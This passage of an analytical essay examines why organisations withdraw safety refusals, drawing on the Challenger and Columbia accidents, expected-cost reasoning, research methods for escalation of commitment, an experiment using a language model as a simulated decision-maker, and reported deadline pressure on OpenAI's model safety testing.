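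The shift in the burden of proof explains how the decision could be reversed, but not why the engineers ended up having to prove their case. The most likely reasons are habit and power.

### Normalisation of deviance

Normalisation of deviance occurs when people gradually come to accept as normal the signals they once treated as warnings. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she arrived at the idea. She had expected Challenger to be a case of misconduct, and she closely examined three apparent rule violations from the Rogers Commission's report. She compared them with NASA's written procedures and concluded that all three complied.

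She then reconstructed the history of decisions about the boosters and found the same sequence repeated. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and classed it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, that judgement became a precedent, and they held later damage to a more permissive standard. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had written the earlier risk assessments.

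The leak check on the nozzle joint shows how this could happen. To test the seals, technicians forced compressed air between the two O-rings. Raising the pressure made the test more reliable but also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. According to the Rogers Commission, the share of flights with O-ring problems in that joint rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes and accepted them because the higher pressure showed that the ring could seal.

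Vaughan adds two causes. Tight budgets and a crowded launch schedule made it normal for engineers as well as managers to compromise between cost and safety. She also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's structure obscures a problem without anyone hiding it. At the lowest level of NASA's flight reviews, people argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the same material filled two pages and took ten minutes, and most of the doubts had dropped out.

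Vaughan's defence of NASA's rule-keeping goes a little too far. In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the boosters because a nozzle joint had come back from an April flight with a primary O-ring that had never sealed and a damaged secondary O-ring. He then waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger. The Rogers Commission saw this as disregard for a safety rule. Vaughan replies that a constraint required an extra review rather than grounding the shuttle, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review.

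Mulloy described the procedure in much the same way. But the Rogers Commission quotes a 1980 Marshall letter that kept a constraint in place until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to think it would not occur on the coming flight. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to Level II, but Arnold Aldrich at Level II apparently never heard of this one. Marshall did not follow all of the rules, though Mulloy was not secretly evading them. Marshall's records show no similar constraint on the joint that later failed.

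*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, is more sympathetic to the managers. It argues that they had studied the joint carefully and concluded that it was not hazardous, so they could not have predicted the accident. They had some grounds for confidence, since seven full-scale motors had fired on the ground without a leak. But workers had crawled inside the test motors to pack in extra putty, which they did not do for flight motors. A NASA committee had also asked in 1980 for test firings at 40 to 90 °F, but NASA did not carry out that programme before the first shuttle flight. The managers may have sincerely believed that the joint was not hazardous, but they had not tested it in the cold.

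Normalisation explains the years of flights with O-ring damage better than it explains the night before the launch. If everybody at Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal, the company would have had no reason to oppose the launch. Its engineers objected because 29 °F was well outside the range they had learned to accept.

The theory does help explain why NASA found the refusal unconvincing. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, notes that Thiokol had previously used the same data to support launches. In February 1985 Thiokol had told Marshall that low temperatures made leaks past the primary ring more likely, and that this was undesirable but acceptable. Eleven months later it used much the same evidence to argue against launching.

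### Customer power and hierarchy

Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, and it was dealing with a major customer. Aerossurance reports that some critics think Thiokol's senior managers were worried about a bid for a new booster contract. It also notes that nobody has proved the popular story of White House pressure.

On this view, the managers weighed an unhappy customer against an accident that might not happen, and they had the authority to overrule the engineers. Boisjoly accepted that authority and told the Rogers Commission that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing from its engineers. Vaughan quotes another engineer who later wished he had done everything in his power to stop the launch, but felt he had not been senior enough.

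This explanation is the simplest and the closest to the commission's finding. But Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company could have stopped the launch just by repeating it. Fear of losing the contract could also have favoured caution, because Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the seals in time.

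### Rational updating

The managers may simply have heard good arguments and lowered their estimate of the danger. They could point to the leak on a warm flight, the test motors and 30 °F gas tests that had shown no leak, and the rings that still sealed after being cut.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to estimate roughly how strong these facts would have to be. Suppose a manager refuses the launch because he thinks the chance of failure is 20%, and would approve it at 2%. The odds of failure would have to fall from 1:4 to 1:49. To justify that change, the new evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely if the seals were safe as if they were not.

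The cut-ring tests fall far short of this. Those rings would have sealed whether or not a cold ring could seat itself in time, so the result is almost no evidence about the effect of cold. The 30 °F tests are more relevant, but the gap in that rig did not open as it does in a real joint. The warm flight showed that cold was not the only cause of leaks, but cold could still make them worse. Lund may well have changed his mind honestly, but if so, he gave this evidence too much weight.

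### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. During its launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that foam had a history similar to that of the O-rings. NASA's original design rules barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the orbiter. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-protection tiles, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of them. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance. But NASA kept flying, and its staff came to see foam damage mainly as something to repair between missions. In 1986 Aldrich cited foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the programme managed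 risk.

In June 1992 a piece of foam measuring about 26 by 10 inches came off near the point where the tank was attached to the orbiter. One NASA office closed the matter as not a safety issue. Another closed it two days before the next flight as an accepted risk, which NASA defined as a real threat that was unlikely to recur. But CAIB found that foam had come off that part of the tank on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, although nobody noticed two of the seven at the time.

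A large piece of foam came off again in October 2002 and hit one of the boosters. CAIB concluded that managers kept flying partly because they wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* gives the target as 19 February 2004, a date NASA had set with Congress in 2001. NASA abandoned its own design rule one flight at a time, so there was no single evening when it first refused to fly with loose foam and then agreed to it.

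Photo analysts noticed the strike on Columbia the day after launch, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. bad.technology's *Columbia Breaks Apart on Re-entry* recounts that engineers asked for satellite or ground-based images of the damage. On 22 January, managers cancelled a request to the Defense Department after finding nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures. The burden of proof had again fallen on the worried engineers. To establish a requirement, they would have had to show that the damage might be serious, and they needed the pictures to do that.

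Columbia had ten more days in orbit, so a shortage of time cannot explain that refusal, and no contractor was giving way to a customer within half an hour. The schedule may have mattered indirectly, because admitting that foam was dangerous would have delayed later flights. CAIB found that the engineers were overruled because of a belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter and the need to keep on schedule.

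Normalisation fits this history better than any other explanation, but Columbia is not an independent test of the theory. Vaughan says in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board, joined its staff as a researcher and wrote a chapter of its report. NASA's records of how it classified each foam strike are stronger support, because they predate her involvement by years.

### The cost of waiting

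Even if we know why an organisation reversed itself, we still need to compare going ahead with waiting, using what people could have known at the time, to judge whether the reversal was wrong.

Let *L* be the loss from an accident and *C* the cost of a delay. Let *p* be the chance of an accident now and *q* the chance after the delay. Going ahead now costs *pL* on average, while waiting costs *C* + *qL*. Going ahead is therefore right only if:

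*C* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*

In words, the delay has to cost more than the loss multiplied by the fall in risk that waiting would bring.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 launches before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in the booster joints. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31 °F and at least 2% at 60 °F. University of Waterloo teaching notes use their paper to show the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. On the teleconference, people had argued mainly about two damaged flights, one cold and one warm. They left out the undamaged flights, nearly all of them in warm weather, which hid much of the link between cold and joint damage.

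With these figures, waiting for 60 °F cuts the risk by 11 percentage points. Suppose the loss is $2 billion, a round number for the hardware that excludes the seven lives. Going ahead was then right only if the delay would have cost more than $220 million.

The estimate is rough. The launch was 22 °F colder than any earlier flight in the data, so the 13% is an extrapolation. Both figures are minimums, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than 11 points. The weather two days later was likely to be in the fifties, not 60 °F.

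But the answer does not depend on the exact number. If a two-day delay cost $5 million, again an invented figure, waiting was worthwhile as long as it cut the risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The cost of waiting two days does not include the months of launches that Mulloy feared losing to a standing 53-degree rule.

The formula compares only the options people put into it. Even a 2% chance of losing a shuttle and its crew may be unacceptable, in which case NASA should have stopped flying until Thiokol had redesigned the joint. After the accident, NASA suspended flights for almost three years and redesigned the joint, according to Aerossurance.

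The same reasoning applies to looking for more information. The value of taking pictures of Columbia's wing was the chance that they would reveal fatal damage, times the chance that NASA could then save the crew, times the loss. CAIB found that managers assumed they could have done nothing about the damage even if they had known of it, which would have made the pictures worthless and refusing them sensible. But the board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home. If the chance of fatal damage was 1% and the chance of a successful rescue was 25%, the pictures were worth 0.25% of the loss, or $5 million on a loss of $2 billion, before counting the crew's lives.

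### When nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody had the 13% estimate on the night of 27 January. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to calculating risks in this way and quotes the agency's former head of reliability: "Statistics don't count for anything".

Suppose the people on the call could say only that waiting would cut the risk by somewhere between zero and 11 percentage points. With a $5 million delay and a $2 billion loss, the break-even point is a quarter of a point. That is inside the range, so the formula gives no answer and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Neither side can prove its case, so the launch waits if those who want to launch must prove that waiting is not worthwhile, and goes ahead if those who want to wait must prove that it is.

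The two possible mistakes differ greatly in cost, though, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to launch. A needless delay wastes $5 million. If the cold really adds 11 points of risk, launching adds an average loss of $220 million, which is $215 million more than the cost of waiting. Even someone who thought the engineers had only a 3% chance of being right about those 11 points, and saw no other benefit in waiting, should have waited, because 3% of $220 million is $6.6 million, more than the $5 million cost of a delay.

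Applied to every objection, this argument would stop NASA from ever launching anything, because anyone can imagine a disaster. An objection should shift the burden of proof only if it describes how the failure would happen, has some evidence behind it, and concerns a danger that waiting would reduce. Thiokol's objection met all three conditions. Waiting can also create dangers, and if it raises the overall risk, safety is not a reason to delay.

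### Dilemmas and errors

The management scholar Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that research on escalation of commitment often mistook dilemmas for errors. In many cases, people received ambiguous feedback, which could mean that the project was failing or that it needed more support. The students in Barry Staw's experiment, for example, saw poor results from a division but could not tell whether more money would help it. It is unfair to call their decision to invest a mistake if they could not have known it was one.

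The O-rings produced this kind of ambiguous feedback. The soot found after the January 1985 flight could mean either that cold had nearly destroyed the shuttle or that the joint could survive 53 °F. Bowen's objection is a good reason not to count every later flight as an error.

The ambiguity explanation is weaker for some of the experiments. In Arkes and Blumer's airline question, the plane's prospects were equally unclear to both groups of students, so ambiguity alone cannot explain why those who heard about the money already spent were much more willing to fund it.

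Ambiguity is also a weaker excuse when people could have reduced it. NASA could have test-fired more booster motors in the cold and photographed Columbia's wing. When a wrong approval would do far more harm than a short delay, unclear evidence is a reason to delay.

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon go further than Bowen and argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that taking past investment into account can be rational. They give three reasons. Past spending may contain information, because a project that has already absorbed a lot of work may be close to success. People who finish what they start may earn a reputation that attracts partners. And a company that has spent most of its money may no longer be able to afford an alternative.

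These are good reasons when they apply, but each one concerns the future, so a decision-maker should be able to state it without mentioning the money already spent. For Challenger, the most relevant point is that past flights provided information. NASA had flown 24 times without losing a shuttle. But even with a 10% risk of losing the shuttle on each flight, NASA would still have had about an 8% chance of getting through all 24. That record was fairly weak evidence of safety, and none of those launches had been nearly as cold.

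A good reputation benefits a company, but Thiokol would have gained that benefit while the astronauts bore most of the risk. The lack of an affordable alternative hardly applies here, since the alternative was a two-day delay.

### Signs that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what investigators should find in the records and testimony:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
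|---|---|---|
| Justified updating | The new reason answers the original objection, and the people who objected agree that it does | The new reason answers a different objection |
| Shifted burden of proof | Estimates of the danger stay the same while the standard of proof changes | Estimates fall and the standard stays the same |
| Normalisation of deviance | Earlier reviews accepted growing damage and used past successes as precedents | The danger is new, or the limits never moved |
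| Customer power or hierarchy | People privately disagree with what they sign, and the decision follows the customer's wishes | They decide the same way when the customer would welcome a delay |
| Escalation of commitment | People with no stake in the project would uphold the refusal | They overturn it just as readily |
| Time pressure | People return to the refusal when they have more time | They still approve after an unhurried review |

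More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, a history of accepted damage can make a refusal look unreasonable, and a powerful customer can then demand proof of danger. But only justified updating gives a reason to think the new decision was better than the old one.

The Challenger decision does badly on that test because the evidence from the cut rings did not address the engineers' objection. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him or asked him to contribute to the final charts, so the managers never found out whether they had answered his objection.

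It also helps to compare how hard people questioned the refusal and the approval. NASA staff asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern. But neither Mulloy nor Hardy recalled anyone asking Kilminster for numbers when he said the secondary ring would seat if the primary one failed.

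## How these decisions are studied

Researchers have studied escalation of commitment and groupthink mainly through experiments, a few famous cases, and statistics from organisations that keep good records, such as basketball teams and banks. They rely on these sources because most reversals don't leave the kind of evidence investigators had after the Challenger accident, which included sworn testimony, the engineers' charts and a signed fax.

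### Role-play and games for money

In a role-play experiment, people read about an imaginary company and say what they would do. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) extended Arkes and Blumer's story of a radar-evading plane to five decisions. Each of 110 students played the vice-president of a technology company and first put between $5 million and $10 million into the plane. They then learned up to four times that it was unfinished and needed more money, and each time they could pay or abandon the plane.

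Using a statistical model fitted to the answers, Jackson and colleagues estimated that about 98% of students were willing to continue at the first of these later decisions and 68% at the fourth. Students grew angrier and less confident as they went on, and those with less confidence were more likely to quit at the next step.

The study could show this gradual loss of commitment, which one-off experiments cannot. But every student read about the same failing project, so we cannot tell whether the money already spent kept them going. Students who quit the project left the study, so the later answers came only from the more persistent ones. The students also gained or lost nothing by their choices.

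*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes a card game that avoids some of these problems. In one version, 49 people played 150 rounds of simplified poker against a computer, for a bonus of up to €8.20. They began each round with 150 points and could see both hands and three of the five shared cards. Betting 50 points revealed a fourth card. They could then quit and keep the remaining 100 points, or bet those as well and finish with 300 if they won and nothing if they lost.

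If *p* is the chance of losing, the last bet is worth 300 × (1 − *p*) points on average, ignoring ties. Quitting is worth 100 points, so the two choices are equal when *p* is two-thirds. A player with an 80% chance of losing should quit, because betting is worth only 60 points on average. Because the better choice can be calculated, *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* can identify mistakes, which role-play experiments usually cannot. It found that people bet too often on bad hands and quit too often on good ones.

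Participants were more likely to place the last bet if they had placed the first one themselves than if a computer adviser had placed it for them, even though they knew the adviser played by the odds. This held after accounting for whether they had liked the hand beforehand. The result is evidence that responsibility matters, but the cards were face up, so people could work out their chances. In 2020 Negrini and colleagues also used real incentives, but their participants knew neither the cost nor the chance of success when they first invested, and responsibility made no difference. A launch decision is more like this experiment than the poker one.

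### Case histories

Experiments last an hour or so, while real projects can run for decades. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) studied an organisation, the Long Island Lighting Company, rather than individuals. The company had planned to build the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York State for about $75 million. It spent billions of dollars and never ran the plant commercially.

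Researchers can use a case history like this to trace how a commitment spreads from a few managers to lenders, regulators and politicians, a process no laboratory could reproduce. They can also study how an organisation finally gets out, which interested Ross and Staw too. But they cannot tell from Shoreham alone which of the many pressures on the company mattered, because there is no otherwise identical plant without those pressures to compare it with.

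A huge overspend does not show that continuing was wrong at each step, since finishing a project can be the better choice even when starting it was a mistake. Judging the Shoreham nuclear plant fairly would require the company's estimates of remaining costs and future income each time it chose to continue.

### Coding an inquiry's records

A historian who believes in groupthink can easily collect only the quotations that fit. To avoid this in their study of Challenger, Esser and Lindoerfer searched the Rogers Commission's report for every statement that bore on an element of the theory (its antecedents, symptoms and defects) and marked each statement as evidence for or against that element. They found no statements about several elements. They were more doubtful about cohesion and biased leadership than the two later narrative studies were, possibly because they counted the negative statements.

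The method can only count what somebody wrote down. The commissioners asked about pressure because they suspected it, so the report contains many statements about pressure. Several witnesses may also have described the same remark. The two-to-one ratio has no baseline for comparison, because commissions don't take testimony about ordinary launches.

Hensley and Griffin used stricter rules in their study of the Kent State gymnasium. According to Esser, they required at least two examples for each element, never used the same example for two symptoms, and dropped evidence from one source if another disputed it. These rules make it harder to diagnose groupthink from one vivid quotation, but they cannot correct for what the sources left out.

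### Q-sorts of historical groups

In a Q-sort, a rater sorts a fixed set of statements about a group from least to most characteristic of it. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) presents a version with 100 statements. Because raters use the same statements for every group, researchers can compare a cabinet with a company board, or either of them with an imaginary group that fits a theory perfectly.

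Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues used this method on ten historical decisions in *Assessing political group dynamics* (1992). They sorted the statements as each source book's author would have, then measured how closely the pattern matched an ideal case of groupthink, other kinds of bad decision-making, and several kinds of careful decision-making.

One study mostly confirmed Janis's own classification and also classed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. It did not class the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran as groupthink, although the attempt ended in disaster and an earlier, more casual study had found all eight symptoms in it. This is encouraging, because a method that judged decisions only by their outcomes would have grouped the rescue attempt with the other failures.

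The Q-sorts still depend on historians who knew the outcomes, and many of these historians may also have read Janis. *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, by Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), used the Q-sort to study both success and failure in the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies. The same design would suit a study of AI developers if people who had been in the meetings were willing to talk about them.

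### Basketball players and bad loans

*The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment* (Camerer and Weber, 1998) found only four statistical studies of escalation outside the laboratory. The best known was *Sunk Costs in the NBA* (Staw and Hoang, 1995). Teams in the National Basketball Association take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. A team that chooses early pays its player a high salary and gives up other players it could have chosen. Once the season starts, though, a team that wants to win should use whoever plays best.

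Staw and Hoang found that players chosen earlier in the draft got more time on court than their performance justified. Each place earlier meant about 23 extra minutes in a player's second season and 14 in his fifth. Players chosen earlier also stayed in the league longer, and teams were less likely to trade them.

Camerer and Weber doubted this and expected the effect to disappear under better controls. They first repeated the original analysis on 229 players from later drafts and got much the same result. They then considered explanations other than escalation. The worst teams choose first, so their new players may have weaker substitutes. Fans may want to see a famous newcomer. Most importantly, draft position may reflect ability that a player's statistics have not yet shown.

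To deal with that last possibility, they first used draft position and past results to predict how well each player would perform, then tested whether draft position still affected playing time after allowing for that prediction. It did, but the effect was about half as large. In the second season it was 14 minutes per place, so a player chosen 20 places earlier than another would get 280 extra minutes, or nearly six full games. The effect was no longer reliable after the third season.

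The effect of draft position persisted when sceptics tested whether it would disappear, which is good evidence that it is real. But Camerer and Weber acknowledge that the teams may just have been too optimistic about their choices and slow to learn. The team that overrates a player most is also the most likely to draft him. If teams were defending their own decisions, a player's draft position should not matter to a new team that didn't draft him, yet its effect did not reliably change after a trade.

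Later studies reached different conclusions. *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (2013) compared players on either side of a cut-off, such as the end of the draft's first round, who should be about equally good. It found little or no difference in playing time. This comparison is cleaner, but it tests only the effect of crossing the cut-off, and the gap between the fifth and twenty-fifth picks may still matter. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) reports research that used salary instead and found that the better paid of two equal performers played slightly more. Salaries may also reflect things a team knows about a player that his statistics miss. On balance, a small effect in the first few years seems likely, but a large or lasting one does not.

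The bank study is closer to a study of the reversal of a decision, because writing off a loan means admitting that an earlier approval has gone bad. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) tested whether banks recognised and wrote off problem loans more readily after senior managers had left. Turnover was positively associated with write-offs, as self-justification theory would predict, since a new manager has no earlier decision to defend.

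A bank with many bad loans may replace its managers because of them, which makes it hard to tell whether a change of manager affects how the bank handles those loans. Sarkar, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left on reaching retirement age, however well the bank was doing. The new chiefs still set aside more money for bad loans and cut lending, which makes it more likely that the change of manager is the cause. This does not prove that the old chiefs were protecting their reputations, because a new chief also has a selfish reason to report losses early, while people will still blame the predecessor.

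### How the choice of cases can mislead

In an invented example, an industry approves 1,100 launches. In 100 of them, someone refused at first and then withdrew the refusal, and in the other 1,000 nobody refused.

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal withdrawn | 5 | 95 |
| Nobody refused | 10 | 990 |

Studying only accidents cannot show whether hurry makes them more likely. Suppose people were in a hurry before 12 of 15 accidents and 868 of 1,085 safe launches. That is 80% of both groups, so accidents were equally likely with or without hurry. A researcher who studied only the accidents could wrongly conclude that hurry is dangerous. Aldag and Fuller's objection to building a theory on fiascos applies here too.

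Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. Suppose raters read the records of the 100 withdrawn refusals with the endings removed. They call 2 of the 5 decisions that led to accidents careless, and 38 of the 95 that did not, which is 40% of each group. Other raters, who know the endings, call 4 of the 5 and 19 of the 95 careless, or 80% and 20%. Carelessness now looks four times as common before accidents, only because these raters knew the outcomes. Removing the endings guards against this, but it is hard to do with Challenger, since any rater who recognises the name knows what happened.

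The 95 withdrawn refusals that ended safely are the easiest to overlook, because nobody holds an inquiry into them. Someone who has heard only of the other five might think that withdrawing a refusal nearly always leads to disaster, although it was safe 95% of the time here. The practice can also look too safe if we count only accidents, since just a third of them followed a withdrawn refusal. When we include the safe launches, the accident rate is 5% after a withdrawn refusal, compared with 1% for other launches.

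Even the complete table would not show that withdrawing refusals caused the extra accidents. People presumably refuse the more dangerous launches, so those would have a worse record no matter who made the final decision or how carefully. Ideally, we would compare launches that went ahead after a refusal was withdrawn with similar launches where the refusal stood, but the latter never took place, and we usually cannot find out how they would have ended.

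### Language models as subjects

Language models offer a cheap way to run thousands of role-play experiments. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials on one OpenAI model, o4-mini. In 2,000 of them they repeated Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, with the model dividing $20 million between two divisions. It gave the previously chosen division these average amounts, in millions of dollars:

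| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The model moved its money to the better division, as most people did in the recent replications, but much more sharply. People in Dhanda and colleagues' replication gave a failing division more money if they had chosen it themselves, while the model gave about half a million dollars less to a failing division if it had made the choice.

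In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division. The rest of this experiment is hard to interpret because, when the division had done well, the model apparently supported leaving it far more often than staying with it.

Barkett and colleagues then had two copies of the model discuss the investment for three rounds after bad results. The pairs escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when the two were equals. If correct, these figures show a striking effect of group structure, but they need checking. The average share of money that the paper reports for each group is identical to that group's escalation rate, and the two averages cannot produce the overall average that the paper reports.

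The most quoted result comes from the last 2,000 trials. Barkett and colleagues told the model that it was a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on that division, and the executive was at risk of losing the job, going through a divorce and facing a child's college fees. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

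The experiment had no comparison group in which the model saw the same two divisions without these pressures, so we don't know how much the pressures added. The stock options are also a problem, because an executive whose savings depend on a division may favour it out of self-interest, without any bias about past spending.

Running 2,000 trials on one model is closer to asking one person the same question repeatedly than to testing 2,000 subjects. The quartiles that Barkett and colleagues report imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter were exactly 83.60%. The large number of trials makes the average very precise for this model and this wording, but it provides little evidence about other models, let alone people.

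Simulated subjects can still help researchers who study people by showing which details of a story change the answers, and so which versions are worth trying on human participants. They are also the right subjects for studying how a company's AI agents will behave when making such decisions themselves.

Experiments on language models do not show how often people escalate, or why. A model's training data probably included descriptions of Staw's experiment and the sunk cost fallacy, so it may give the textbook answer. When a prompt describes a desperate executive, the model may write what such a character would do in a story. It also has no job to lose and does not get tired. Barkett and colleagues did not vary deadlines, so their results do not show how time pressure affects escalation.

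### What a study of AI releases would need

The same problems would affect any study of release decisions at AI developers. Four kinds of evidence would help most, and only parts of them are public:

| Evidence needed | Usually public | Usually not public |
|---|---|---|
| Dated recommendations | Release dates, and test results in system cards (a developer's reports on a model's tests and safeguards) | What each team recommended before the release, and when it changed its advice |
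| Who could stop the release | The formal rules, where a safety framework gives them | Whether those people heard the objections, and whether they had ever stopped a release |
| Comparable uneventful releases | The releases and their system cards | The discussions before them, and plans that the company quietly refused |
| Dissent | Resignation statements, leaks, and some court or legislative testimony | Objections from people who stayed and said nothing outside |

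Researchers need the dates to see whether a position was reversed. A company normally publishes a system card after it has decided, so the card, like the fax Thiokol sent after its caucus, gives the final position and the reasons for it. A researcher who had only the fax would not know that Thiokol had opposed the launch three hours earlier.

Looking only at formal authority can also mislead researchers. Arnold Aldrich could have stopped Challenger's launch, but nobody told him about the refusal. A study would need to establish who had the power to stop a release and what they knew at the time.

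Public dissent is a poor sample of all dissent. People who resign or leak probably feel more strongly than those who stay, and they may have other grievances. Confidentiality agreements and fear of losing their careers keep others quiet. A release with no public objections may still have had several inside the company. Finding those objections would require the company's cooperation or an inquiry that can compel people to testify, as witnesses did under oath before the Rogers Commission.

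Researchers could guard against hindsight bias without anyone's permission. On the day of each major release, they could record how long testing had lasted, whether the company had announced a date in advance, and who had objected publicly. They could then rate the decision before anyone knew how it would turn out. Including every major release, not only the controversial ones, would also add uneventful cases to the sample.

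Such a study would probably have to compare how companies decide, because disasters are too rare to compare. Suppose, as in the invented launches, that 5% of releases after a withdrawn refusal go badly, compared with 1% of other releases. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 280 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no AI developer has made anything like that many major releases after withdrawing a refusal. With a few dozen cases and access to the records, researchers could still find out whether anyone answered the original objection before the company went ahead.

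## AI models released against a deadline

Public knowledge of AI release decisions comes mostly from leaks, resignations and developers' own publications. These sources reveal part of the discussion behind several OpenAI decisions between 2024 and 2026. In some cases, staff complained that they had too little time. In another, good test results outweighed testers' doubts. In the most recent, OpenAI paused some work on a model and released the model about four weeks later.

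### Who decides and who sets the date

Before a release, OpenAI's staff and outside specialists test whether the model could help somebody do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The company's Preparedness Framework for safety has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its first model to reach the Critical threshold, describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders then decide. The group can advise against a release, but, as at Thiokol, the people who make the final choice are also responsible for the business.

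Other developers have similar arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers keep discretion at key decision points, and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions.

Competition and fundraising often influence launch dates. In *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) cite sources who said OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's debut for 13 May 2024 because Google's developer conference began the next day. OpenAI released another model, o1, that September while it was trying to raise up to $7 billion. One source said Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted o1 released quickly, largely to impress potential investors. OpenAI disputes such accounts and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

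Planned share listings have since added to the pressure. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both filed in the summer of 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. A coming listing could push a company to release a model sooner, because investors like a strong new product, or to take more care, because they would dislike a serious accident.

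The companies chose all of these deadlines. OpenAI could not move Google's conference, but it chose to launch before the conference, and launching later would have meant less publicity. Unlike bad weather, a rival can also respond. If each company treats the other's next launch as its own deadline, both may have less time to test than either wanted.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, three people said that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party celebrating the launch.

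A source told Kahn and colleagues that the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when they asked, but this time she said the date could not change.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI had also held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat the experience. Kahn and colleagues' source said, however, that the testing was not entirely finished or verified by the launch, and that OpenAI went ahead on the safety team's preliminary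 finding that the model was safe.

The party, the most quoted detail, is weak evidence of bias, because companies have to plan launches in advance and the staff expected GPT-4o to pass. The fallback plan is more informative about the decision. In April, the testing team had agreed with company leaders that if the evaluations revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it much easier to reject the newer version, because the company could still keep its launch date. But the plan could only help with problems that the testers found before 13 May.

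According to the same source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, which is a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk as medium, and said at the time that it would not release a model with a high or critical risk. The company replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely.

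The tests may well have been flawed, but the argument from safe use is less convincing. Mass use soon reveals common and obvious faults, but a user who believes something false that a chatbot told them has no reason to report it. Similarly, NASA's 24 successful flights were good evidence against frequent failures but much weaker evidence against rare ones.

Time pressure is well supported, since OpenAI's representative conceded that the schedule was tight and said the company had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. There is less support for calling the decision a reversal, because the safety teams reportedly asked for more time, which is different from advising against the release and then withdrawing that advice. Groupthink does not fit well with the open complaints. Escalation of commitment could explain why the date did not move, but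 so could a wish to beat Google. The burden of proof may have shifted, if the leaders accepted a preliminary finding where they would normally have required a finished one. Settling that would require the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and a list of the tests still unfinished on the day.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, described safety work done to meet a shipping date as "rushed and not very solid". He resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o launched, so his remark suggests that GPT-4o was not the first release OpenAI had rushed.

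### o1 and o3

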